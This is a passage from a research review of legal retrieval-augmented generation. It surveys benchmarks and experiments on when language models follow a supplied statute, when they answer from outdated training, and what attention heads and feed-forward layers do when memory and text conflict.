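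Some of the oracle passages may also not have answered their questions. Pandey chose them by searching for the words of the answer, and a passage can contain the right date or name without answering the question. The document collection was only a 2% sample of Wikipedia, yet it yielded a match for 75.6% of the questions, so some of the matches were probably coincidences. The study is a warning about running RAG on very small models, but we can't infer from it how a legal RAG system built on a large model will treat a statute.

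### US bar exam questions and housing statutes

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) introduces two legal datasets that allow an oracle test. Bar Exam QA contains about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam and from practice exams. Each question has four options and a passage that supports the right answer. A law student found the passages for the historical questions through legal research, and those for the practice questions came from the publisher's answer key. Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions on state housing law. It comes from a database on eviction law, for which legally trained researchers looked up the answers and recorded the statutes they relied on.

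Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy with no passage, with retrieved passages and with the annotated passage, which they call the gold passage:

| Model and dataset | No passage | Retrieved | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, bar exam | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, housing | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, bar exam | 37.8% | 45.0% (best retriever) | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, housing | 58.8% | 70.3% (best retriever) | 75.3% |
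| Llama 3 70B, bar exam | 52.2% | not tested | 68.8% |

For GPT-4o-mini on housing law, replacing the retrieved statute with the right one lowers the error rate only from 28% to 22%, so most of the errors remain even when the search is perfect, as in the invented example at the start. On the bar exam, the retrieved passages barely helped this model. Poor search is a likely reason, since the retriever placed the gold passage among the first ten results for only 14% of the questions.

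The remaining 22% on housing law is better read as an upper limit on the rate of contradiction, because a wrong yes or no does not always contradict the statute. Many of the questions were originally multiple-choice, and Zheng and colleagues split them into one yes-or-no question per option. The statutes attached to the original question do not necessarily settle every option. On the bar exam, a model can also misapply the rule in the passage to the facts without contradicting the rule itself. The two Llama models had the same gold passages, and the larger one scored 11 points higher, so at least some of the smaller model's errors came from its own limits and not from the passages. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

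### Canadian case law

CanLegalRAGBench, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, evaluates individual claims using 532 questions based on real Canadian cases. A language model wrote the questions in the style of lawyers and lay people, and law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. Three generators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4-E4B and Qwen 3.5-9B) answered the questions, first with ordinary retrieval and then with a search confined to the documents that the law students and paralegal had used. The second condition only approximates an oracle test, because the retriever still selected the excerpts and could leave out the decisive paragraph.

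A judge model then checked every claim against the text that the generator had received:

| Generator | Unsupported claims, ordinary retrieval | Unsupported claims, right documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 25.5% | 20.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 29.0% | 25.1% |

Supplying the right documents lowered the share of unsupported claims by only 2 to 5 points, but raised the share of claims that the experts' reference answers supported by 14 to 16 points. The two measures respond differently because an answer can be faithful to the wrong cases. Better search brings in the right cases, but it does much less to stop the generator from making claims that go beyond them.

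The judge model was also too strict. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 25 of the claims it had rejected in answers Gemma wrote when given the right documents. About 42% of the rejections were unfair, mostly of introductory sentences or reasonable summaries of several cases. The other 58% of the claims contained real errors. If the sample is typical, about 12% of Gemma's claims contained such errors, though with so few claims reviewed, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8% to 15%. These errors include more than contradictions, such as correct statements attributed to the wrong document.

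Several of the real errors fit the explanations above. In one, the source gave a responsibility to a government commission, but the answer gave it to the applicant. In another, the retrieved document discussed both solicitor-client privilege and litigation privilege, which protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, and the answer applied the test for litigation privilege to solicitor-client privilege. The reviewers found no case in this sample where the model had added outside knowledge, but found two in a sample of 25 from Gemini's answers with ordinary retrieval. That sample also contained the clearest contradiction, in which a long judgment at the start of the context stated that solicitor-client privilege prevents a certain disclosure and the answer cited it for the opposite. These counts are too small to rank the causes. The closed-book run is also needed because a reviewer who sees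 only the answer and its sources can't tell whether the model misread a sentence or answered from memory.

### German exam essays

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task with 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law. The model has to write a complete legal opinion that identifies each issue, states the requirements of the relevant provision, applies them to the facts and reaches a conclusion. The reference solutions run to about 7,000 words and cite 52 provisions on average. Three AI judges compare each opinion with the reference solution and score it from 0 to 100, and the median is the final score.

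In the oracle condition, seven models received the full text of the provisions cited in the reference solution, except for the 9% missing from the collection. Their scores rose by 2.2 to 5.9 points. The best of the seven, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, went from 43.8 to 47.9. Ordinary retrieval helped even less. No search method raised any model's score by more than 4.1 points, even though the best method found nearly seven times as large a share of the cited provisions as the simplest one, partly by returning fifty passages instead of ten.

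The prompts with statutes contained extra instructions, such as a note that the selection was incomplete and partly irrelevant. To check whether these instructions explained the gain, Zubaer and colleagues gave three of the models the names of the provisions without their text. The scores then changed by between −0.2 and +0.6 points. So the text of the law does help, but not by much.

Omission seems to be the main problem in these essays, so their low marks don't show that the models ignored or contradicted the statutes. Without retrieval, the essays cited an average of 14.5 provisions, compared with 52 in the solutions. Even with the texts in the prompt, no model cited more than 41% of the provisions in the solutions. A model that interpreted section 574b correctly would still score badly if its essay never raised the issue of form.

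The scoring may also miss contradictions. Zubaer and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, re-mark 21 of the essays. Its ranking was similar to the three judges', but the judges seemed more lenient towards invented provisions and reversed results. No human examiner has marked any of the essays. The seven models in the retrieval tests were also not the strongest. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 without any statutes and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, and nobody has tested how much the oracle texts would raise their scores.

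### Right answers that don't depend on the text

A high score in an oracle test can also mislead, because the model may already know the answers. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (Cengiz, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 300 three-option questions from the entrance exams for Polish legal traineeships, asking for both the answer and the provision it rested on. The model got 92.7% of the answers right with no documents and 94.3% with the governing article supplied. Judged by answers alone, retrieval hardly matters here, and P(error | miss) is so low that the decomposition would attribute few errors even to a poor retriever. But if parliament amended one of the articles, the model could no longer rely on its memory of that article.

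The two conditions differ in how often the model named the governing provision, which it did for 47.0% of the questions from memory and 70.3% in the oracle test. For 36 of the questions, Cengiz could not identify the article or did not have it in the collection, so some of the remaining failures are not the model's fault. When Cengiz supplied articles chosen at random from the correct act, the share of correct citations fell to 37.7%, below the 47.0% from memory. A retriever that finds the right statute but the wrong section can therefore lead to fewer correct citations than one that returns nothing.

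## When does a model answer from training instead of the statute in the prompt?

The model that did so well on the Polish exam from memory was relying on law still in force. To test what happens when memory and text disagree, researchers create a knowledge conflict. They record a model's answer to a question without documents, add a document that contradicts the answer, and ask again. If the model repeats its first answer, training has overridden the text. Published override rates range from under 1% to 75%, and much of the spread comes from how researchers produced the document.

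### Swapped names, invented passages and real documents

Longpre and colleagues (2021) altered real passages by swapping one name for another. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example in which a passage about the gates of heaven names the fashion designer Mary Quant as keeper of the keys, although everything else in the passage still points to Saint Peter. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model write new passages supporting false answers. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a royal palace and an official website as evidence.

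*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the first study and followed it about 96% of the time in the second. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, since a passage with one wrong name in it still contains clues to the original, while a passage written from scratch does not. Results within the first study also varied widely. Kortukov and colleagues report that models kept their original answers in up to 20% of cases on one set of questions and up to 75% on another, drawn from news articles.

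In both experiments the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, so a model that ignored the document, as in the Mary Quant example, gave the correct answer. In a legal RAG system, the document is usually right and the model's memory is out of date.

Kortukov and colleagues asked models general-knowledge questions without documents and kept the questions that the models got wrong. They removed cases in which the wrong answer was compatible with the source passage, then gave the models the real passage, which contained the right answer. For example, one model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage gave the disease as cholera.

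The three main models repeated their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer in 77.0% of cases, its old answer in 1.6% and some other wrong answer in 21.3%. It therefore repeated its old answer in only about one in fourteen of its errors. In the rest, it gave neither its old answer nor the one in the passage.

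This is good evidence against override as a general explanation, but it may not apply to statutes. A model that gets Tesla's illness wrong may have been guessing, and a guess is easy to replace. But a model could have learned the old signature rule for tenants from many consistent sources. Kortukov and colleagues also tested models from 2023 on short passages.

### When the prompt contains the old answer

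In many of the remaining overrides, the passage also mentioned the model's old answer. For Llama 2 7B, this was true of 32% to 88% of overrides, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. For example, when asked who the main performer at the Super Bowl halftime show was, the model gave its old answer, Beyoncé, even though she was listed in the passage as a guest and Coldplay as the headliner. Across models and question sets, an override was between 1 and 11 percentage points more likely when the passage mentioned the old answer.

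Kortukov and colleagues tested whether the mention itself was responsible by adding the old answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On one question set, this raised Llama 2 7B's override rate from 0.4% to 12.0%. Removing the old answer from passages that contained it lowered the rate by less than two points, and some of the answers that changed were still wrong. Part of the effect may be ordinary distraction, since a small model might also repeat a stray answer it had never given before. Larger models seemed less prone to the problem but still had it.

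Texts about amended law often include the old rule alongside the new one. The act that amended section 574b, for instance, contains both the old wording and its replacement, and an article explaining the change to tenants will usually describe both rules. If a retriever finds either text, the model receives the correct law but is more likely to answer from training than if it had received only the current section.

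With an amending act, the generator must also edit the statute before it can apply the rule. *Three Regimes* and similar experiments state the new fact in full, whereas an amending act may only give instructions for replacing words in a text that is not in the prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models merging such instructions into a statute produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. An inexact text can still be correct in substance. A system that stores consolidated statutes avoids this editing.

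### Confidence, plausibility and the wording of the task

ClashEval (2024), a benchmark that pairs questions with altered documents, found that models were more likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own, and less likely to adopt it the further it was from a realistic value. If the same holds for statutes, a model should accept a change in the standard limitation period from three years to four, the kind of small change most real amendments make, more readily than a change to three hundred.

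Jeripity Venkata tried to explain the conflicting results by separating three situations: the model sees only a document and a question, the model commits to an answer before it sees the document, or the prompt states which source to use. The experiment gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar subjects, each with a one-sentence document that stated a false answer. The table shows how often each model followed the document. The last column comes from a smaller run of 100 questions.

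| Model | Document and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the prompt told the five models to use only the document, they all did so essentially every time. This instruction had a larger effect than any other factor in the study. Most legal RAG systems give a similar instruction, so these results suggest that their models should rarely answer from training instead of the retrieved statute.

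The middle column matters for lawyers who use a chatbot. Suppose V's lawyer asks whether M's emailed objection was valid, gets an answer based on the old rule, and then pastes in the current section 574b. The model may repeat its earlier answer because it is now part of the conversation. The answer has to come from a real earlier turn, though. When Jeripity Venkata wrote "You said" followed by the model's answer in a single prompt, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time. DeepSeek's figure in the middle column is low partly because about a quarter of its replies chose neither answer.

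Well-known facts were harder to displace. After committing themselves, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 95% of the time on the most obscure third of the questions but only about 71% of the time on the best-known third. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by monthly Wikipedia page views and fitted a logistic regression for each model:

log[P(follow) / (1 − P(follow))] = α + β · log(views + 1)

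The estimates of β lay between −0.38 and −0.50, so each 2.7-fold increase in page views (roughly one unit on the logarithmic scale) cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. Gemini's result was less robust than the others. Page views are a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in training, which suggests that models would be most likely to answer from the old text when the best-known provisions of a code are amended.

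Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are less reassuring about instructions in *Task Matters*. They first identified the answer each model gave consistently across several phrasings of a question, then supplied passages that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, one model answered that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The cause was the gravity of Mars in a plausible contradiction and a dance party in an absurd one.

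Even when told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. It also failed to ignore the passage reliably when told to answer only from memory. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

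Jeripity Venkata found that models almost always followed the document, while Sun and colleagues found a 31-point loss. The studies used different models, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to copy a name out of a sentence. The conflict also had little effect when Sun and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence from the passage. The loss appeared when models had to explain their reasoning and choose among four answers. Sun and colleagues also kept only firmly held answers. In Jeripity Venkata's study, GPT-5.5 answered just 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of its "conflicts" were between the document and a wrong guess.

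Applying an amended statute has features of both. The change is usually plausible, which makes the model more likely to follow the text. But the model can't copy the answer to M's question from the statute. It has to work out whether an email counts as "text form" and whether that makes the objection valid. A model may quote the new section correctly and still return to the old reasoning before it reaches a conclusion.

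### German questions about amended law

In the most relevant legal test, Prior and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write 697 questions and answers from successive versions of six German statutes, covering civil, commercial, tax, building and criminal procedure law. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them. Rejected questions often concerned an editorial change or had the same answer under both versions.

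The M and V case is one of 115 questions about law that changed after the tested models' training ended. The other 197 questions test the reverse situation, in which the events took place before an amendment and the older version governs. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 although a judge is available. The order was unlawful because the police did not get this power until an amendment in August 2017, so a model that applies today's law gets the wrong result. Of these 197 questions, 84 require several provisions.

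Each model answered in four settings: with no documents, with web search, and with two RAG systems that searched only the versions in force on the relevant date. One RAG system used the vector search described at the start of this report. In the other, the model picked sections from the statute's table of contents. Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers against the reference solutions, and its scores agreed well with those of a legal expert who checked 192 of them. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks for the legal outcome:

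| Questions and model | No documents | Web search | Table of contents | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law: GPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| New law: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| Old law, one provision: GPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Old law, one provision: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
| Old law, one provision: DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
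| Old law, several provisions: GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 57.1 |
| Old law, several provisions: Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| Old law, several provisions: DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 39.3 |

The first column measures stale memory, because the prompts contained no statute to contradict. The results are even worse than they look. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so a model can be right by luck, and neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 3.7 got full marks for its reasoning on any new-law question. The models seldom expressed doubt. Claude did refuse 22 of the 115 questions, but that was arguably the right response, because the prompt had told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and there weren't any.

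Claude's score on these questions rose from 24.3% to 87.0% when the search could retrieve the amended law, so it mostly stopped relying on whatever it had learned of the old rules. Even then, 15 of Claude's 115 answers and 19 of GPT-5.1's did not get full marks for the outcome.

We can't tell how many of these were overrides, since Prior and colleagues report neither how often the search found the decisive section nor an oracle test. Their scores for using the correct version of the law give a rough upper limit. With vector search, 25% of GPT-5.1's answers and 30% of Claude's fell short of full marks on this measure. The date filter should have kept superseded versions out of the prompt, so an answer that applied one probably drew on training. But the model may have relied on training because the search missed the new section, leaving no text to override.

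On old-law questions about one provision, Claude Opus 4.5 got 78.8% right and DeepSeek V3.2 got 50.4%. Both used the same vector search, but each model had to name the statute to search. The statutes were well-known German codes, so wrong choices of statute are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap. DeepSeek therefore probably got many questions wrong even when it had retrieved the right text. It is unclear whether it answered from the newer law in its training data or reasoned badly.

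GPT-5.2 had a different weakness, refusing to answer. With vector search, it missed full marks 36 times on questions requiring several provisions, and it refused 20 times. The judge probably scored refusals as failures. If so, more than half of the 36 misses were refusals rather than answers that contradicted the law.

Web search helped Claude a good deal, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than with no documents on the old-law questions. With web search, all the models scored higher on recent events than on older ones, by 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With no documents or with RAG, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines, which tend to return current versions of a statute. A model that follows the current section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure will get the 2017 blood sample wrong because the search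 returned the wrong version, not because the model answered from training.

### Which version does training favour?

Models can also be biased towards new law, although their answers to the new-law questions suggest a bias towards old law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021, but those statutes still govern many disputes that began before then. The models had to name the applicable provisions in the right version. Each model's score was the number of provisions it chose correctly divided by the number selected by the model, the court or both.

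All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 0.70 on cases under the new Code and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. After weighting, 69% to 94% of each model's errors came from citing the Code where an earlier statute governed. Some of these mistakes may have been harmless, because a new article can lead to the same result as the one it replaced.

Given the text of a provision, the models could tell whether it came from the Code or from its predecessor 88% to 100% of the time. They also answered more than 80% of abstract questions about transitional rules correctly, so ignorance of the old law was not the main problem. When the prompt included a hint about the timing of laws, Gemini's score on old-law cases rose from 0.13–0.15 to about 0.5. Claude's rose from under 0.03 but stayed below 0.16. Without a hint, more reasoning effort helped neither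 model much.

The Code was already in force when these models' training data was collected, so they had ample opportunity to learn it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could not have learned the German amendments from their training. In both cases, the models seem to favour the version that their training presented as current. When that version is wrong, a date in the facts is often not enough to make them switch.

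Chatbots can still apply the old version of a law years after a reform. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on ten cases involving India's 2018 amendment to the law on enforcing contracts and related developments. GPT-5.2 got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, compared with 80% to 100% on two groups of cases about older doctrine. The wrong answers tended to follow the earlier law, possibly because decades of judgments under the old statute outweigh a few years of judgments under the new one, but ten cases are too few to establish that.

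Benchmark answer keys also go out of date. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), which presents a Chinese legal model, found that amendments had made some answers in LawBench, a widely used Chinese benchmark, wrong under current law. Its evaluation therefore instructed models to answer as of September 2023. Without such a date, a benchmark can penalize a model that follows the current statute and reward one that answers from the old text in its training data.

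### Experiments with the new text supplied

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) in effect ran an oracle test on invented law. Law students wrote 180 fictitious amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, each with a multiple-choice question about a scenario. The amendment changed the correct answer to the question. The researchers trained two of the four models further on existing Chinese law to make sure they had learned the old rules. The other two were already specialised legal models.

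| Model | No new law | New article supplied | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 42.2% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 41.7% | 49.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatLaw-13B | 27.2% | 45.0% | 22.8% |
| LegalAID-7B | 37.2% | 43.9% | 35.0% |

Supplying the right article helped every model, but they still got 36% to 56% of the questions wrong. Poor legal reasoning explains many of these errors better than memory of the old law does, although the models may have answered some questions from memory instead of from the article. Every answer had changed, so a model that knew the old law and applied it perfectly would have scored zero without the new article. The models scored 27% to 42% without it (first column), so they were not applying the old law reliably.

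The keyword search barely helped, and it slightly hurt three of the models. It searched a collection that held both versions of each amended article, labelled "previous version" and "latest version", so the prompt could include the old rule, the new one or neither. This resembles the situation where Kortukov and colleagues found more overrides, but Wang and colleagues don't separate the effect of including the old text from the effect of missing the article.

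The researchers also trained the models further on the amendments. Three of the four models could then recite 77% to 94% of the new articles word for word, but their scores on the scenarios hardly changed. Small models can evidently know a statute's wording without being able to apply it, whether the wording comes from training or from the prompt.

Supplying the text of a law helps most clearly when a model has to recite it. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one model plans the searches, a second filters the results and a third writes the answer. In a test on 500 LawBench questions that ask for the wording of a provision, adding retrieval improved the score on 364. When asked about Article 14 of China's consumer protection law, the model without retrieval gave an older version that lacked a clause on protecting personal information, while the system with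 retrieval gave the current article.

In this example, the text clearly corrected an outdated memory, but the task was easy because the database contained only laws in force, the question named the article, and the answer was a copy of the passage. Sun and colleagues found that conflicts between memory and text do little damage in this kind of task.

Models can follow the supplied text over their training even when the text is wrong. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested models on how European Union laws repeal, extend and correct one another. They altered the source documents, for instance by changing the date a law took effect or the cases it covered. Although the prompt explicitly allowed models to discount misleading text, the models tended to trust false material that looked authoritative over what they had learned in training. This tendency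 was stronger in larger models.

A model that accepts forged statutes is a security problem for lawyers, but this behavior also suggests that it would accept a real new amendment. The model has no more reason to accept an amendment passed after its training than a well-made forgery, since both contradict what it learned and both read like law.

### How much of the problem in law is override?

There is good reason to think that override is a main cause of contradictions in legal answers. Statutes change while the judgments, textbooks and web pages about the old version stay in circulation, so outdated rules are the kind of well-attested facts that proved hard to displace. The models in Huang and colleagues' study could state the transitional rules but still ignored them in actual cases. Legal prompts also often contain material that makes overrides more likely, such as an earlier answer in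 the same conversation or passages that quote the previous wording. A correct citation does not rule out an override, because Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found in *Cited but Not Consulted* that naming a law is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

However, most of these findings concern models that had to choose the law themselves. When researchers supply a plausible text and tell a recent model to use it, the model nearly always does. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 24% to 87% on amended German law once it had a dated search. Zhao and colleagues' reviewers likewise found very little outside knowledge in the Canadian answers they checked. In the experiments where models failed despite having the right text, their errors often don't look like answers recalled from training. Llama 2's wrong answers were mostly new, and the LeKUBE models weren't applying the old law consistently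 even before they saw the amendment.

Current models will mostly follow the statute in the prompt when it is a single, clear provision in force on the relevant date. They seem more likely to answer from training when the prompt contains two versions of the rule or only an amending act, or when they have already given the outdated answer.

These studies don't establish the override rate for a frontier model applying a recently amended statute to facts. Researchers could measure it by comparing closed-book and oracle answers to Prior and colleagues' 115 new-law questions. That comparison would separate overrides from missed provisions and misreadings among the 13% to 17% of vector-search answers that didn't get full marks for the outcome.

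## What happens inside a model when memory and text disagree?

Comparing closed-book and oracle answers can show that a model relied on its training, but not how this happened. To find out, researchers trace the calculation that produces a word and change parts of it, using open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most use prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", which contradict a fact the model learned in training.

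### How a network raises the probability of a word

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer, and both add something to the vector. At one position in the text, layer *l* computes

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the sum of what the heads add and mₗ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits:

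P(A) / P(B) = exp(logit A − logit B)

If a component raises the logit of candidate word A by 1 relative to that of candidate word B, it multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 2.7. Because the contributions add up, researchers can estimate how much each head and each layer added to each candidate word's logit. The estimates are approximate because what later layers add depends partly on what earlier ones added.

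An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each token so far a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a transformed weighted average of those tokens' vectors to the vector at the current position. In a copying head, a large weight on "London" raises the logit of "London". A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It compares the vector at that position with patterns learned in training and adds a stored vector for each pattern that matches. These additions could raise the logit of "Warsaw".

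Suppose an answer to the tenant M has reached the words "the objection must be in". A copying head with a large attention weight on "text" in the supplied section 574b would raise the logit of "text", while a feed-forward layer shaped by the old law might raise "written". The two roles overlap, however, because attention heads also take part in recall. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that early feed-forward layers add facts about a subject at the subject's position, and that later attention heads carry the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several such mechanisms that together produce the right answer, though none is sufficient alone.

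### One head and the capital of Poland

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired every country with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26% of the time. The researchers then measured how far each of the model's 384 attention heads favoured one answer over the other, using 200 of the prompts.

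The researchers then multiplied the output of the strongest memory head by −0.7. This raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers to 4%. Before the change, the model had given the memorised answer more often for countries that were common in its training data. The change removed this effect.

The negative multiplier makes the head's contribution count against the memorised answer, rather than just switching the head off. The result shows that one head can control the outcome, but not that the head normally accounts for a 60-point difference.

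Strengthening the same head to push the model towards memory was less effective, raising memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The head also promoted geographical words in particular. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, the same settings reduced both memorised and text-based answers and produced more invalid ones. So the head probably doesn't control the choice between memory and text in general.

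### Attending to a word and suppressing it

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts covering a wider range of facts, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The memorised answer, here "Apple", ranked above the prompt's answer, "Google", in only 4% of cases for GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and 30% for Pythia-6.9B.

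Two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads supplied about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the memorised answer. They put most of their attention weight on "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". Multiplying those weights by five raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

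If larger models also work this way, a model could attend to the right words of a statute and become less likely to repeat them. When software highlights the passages that receive the most attention, the highlighting would then be poor evidence that the answer relies on those passages.

### Switching heads off

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on questions about capital cities that the models could answer from memory. They set parts of the network to zero and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. Feed-forward layers mattered early in the network but very little later. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, where some heads raised the probability of the memorised capital and others raised that of the capital in the prompt.

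The researchers then switched off the heads that draw on the prompt. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the heads that draw on memory instead raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The researchers had chosen the heads using capital cities, but the method also worked on questions about languages, countries and continents.

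For Llama 2 7B, the format of the text made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of answers that came from the prompt when the wrong capital appeared in a single sentence, and when GPT-3.5 had rewritten that sentence as a document:

| Method | Single sentence | Document |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.7 | 4.0 |
| Instruction to use the text | 96.6 | 2.2 |
| Heads switched off | 97.4 | 73.4 |
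| Both | 98.8 | 85.3 |

The instruction worked when the text was a single sentence but failed when it was a document. The same failure did not occur in GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, so longer text does not cause it in every model. With five retrieved passages on ordinary general-knowledge questions, switching off attention heads improved recall of the right answer by only 6.2% on average.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues may help explain errors about amended law. They put two sentences in the prompt, one with the true capital and one with a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the prompt instead of drawing it from memory. Such copying could explain why Kortukov and colleagues found that models return to an old answer more often when the passage mentions it. If the prompt contains both versions of section 574b, a generator might copy the old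 wording because its training favours that version.

### ReDeEP and full-length answers

The experiments so far involve answers of one or two words. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied longer RAG answers by Llama 2 7B Chat. It used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, news summaries and texts written from structured data, in which human annotators marked the errors. "Hallucination" here covers both contradicted and unsupported claims.

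The researchers gave each attention head a context score. They took the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights, averaged their final-layer vectors to get *e*, and compared *e* with the vector *x* of the token at the end of the text so far:

context score = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*x*‖)

A high context score means that the model is writing something similar to the text it attends to. The memory score for each feed-forward layer is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-word probabilities just before and just after that layer. It is zero if the layer doesn't change the probabilities.

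In hallucinated answers, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores on average, and the late feed-forward layers had higher memory scores. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads. In 77.5% of the hallucinations tested, the model had attended to text that exposed the error, so the information was lost later. Sun, Zang and colleagues suspect that this loss is caused by suppressing heads like those in GPT-2 small.

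To test for a causal link, researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of truthful answers significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did. Jeripity Venkata describes both mechanisms as causally validated, which slightly overstates the result. The experiment shows that these components matter for truthful answers, but it is weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations in normal use, where the layers' output is not amplified tenfold.

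The memory score is also a rough measure, because it records how much a layer changes the prediction, whether or not the change comes from a remembered fact. Jin and colleagues found the late feed-forward layers almost dispensable, which is hard to reconcile with *ReDeEP*, although naming a city is a very different task from writing a summary. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that removing most of the examined neurons barely changed the models' predictions, which also casts doubt on feed-forward layers as the main store of knowledge.

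Sun, Zang and colleagues combined the two scores into a hallucination detector. On RAGTruth, its best versions reached an AUC of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 for three Llama models, compared with 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71 for the best rival methods. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random truthful one, so 0.5 would be chance. The scores are clearly informative, but if weak copying and strong recall explained most hallucinations, we would expect a larger improvement over rival methods. Better measures of copying and recall might produce one.

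### Replications and challenges

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) confirmed most of the findings of Ortu and colleagues on the original two models. But on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the best interventions raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the important attention heads are less concentrated in this model or the method fails to find them.

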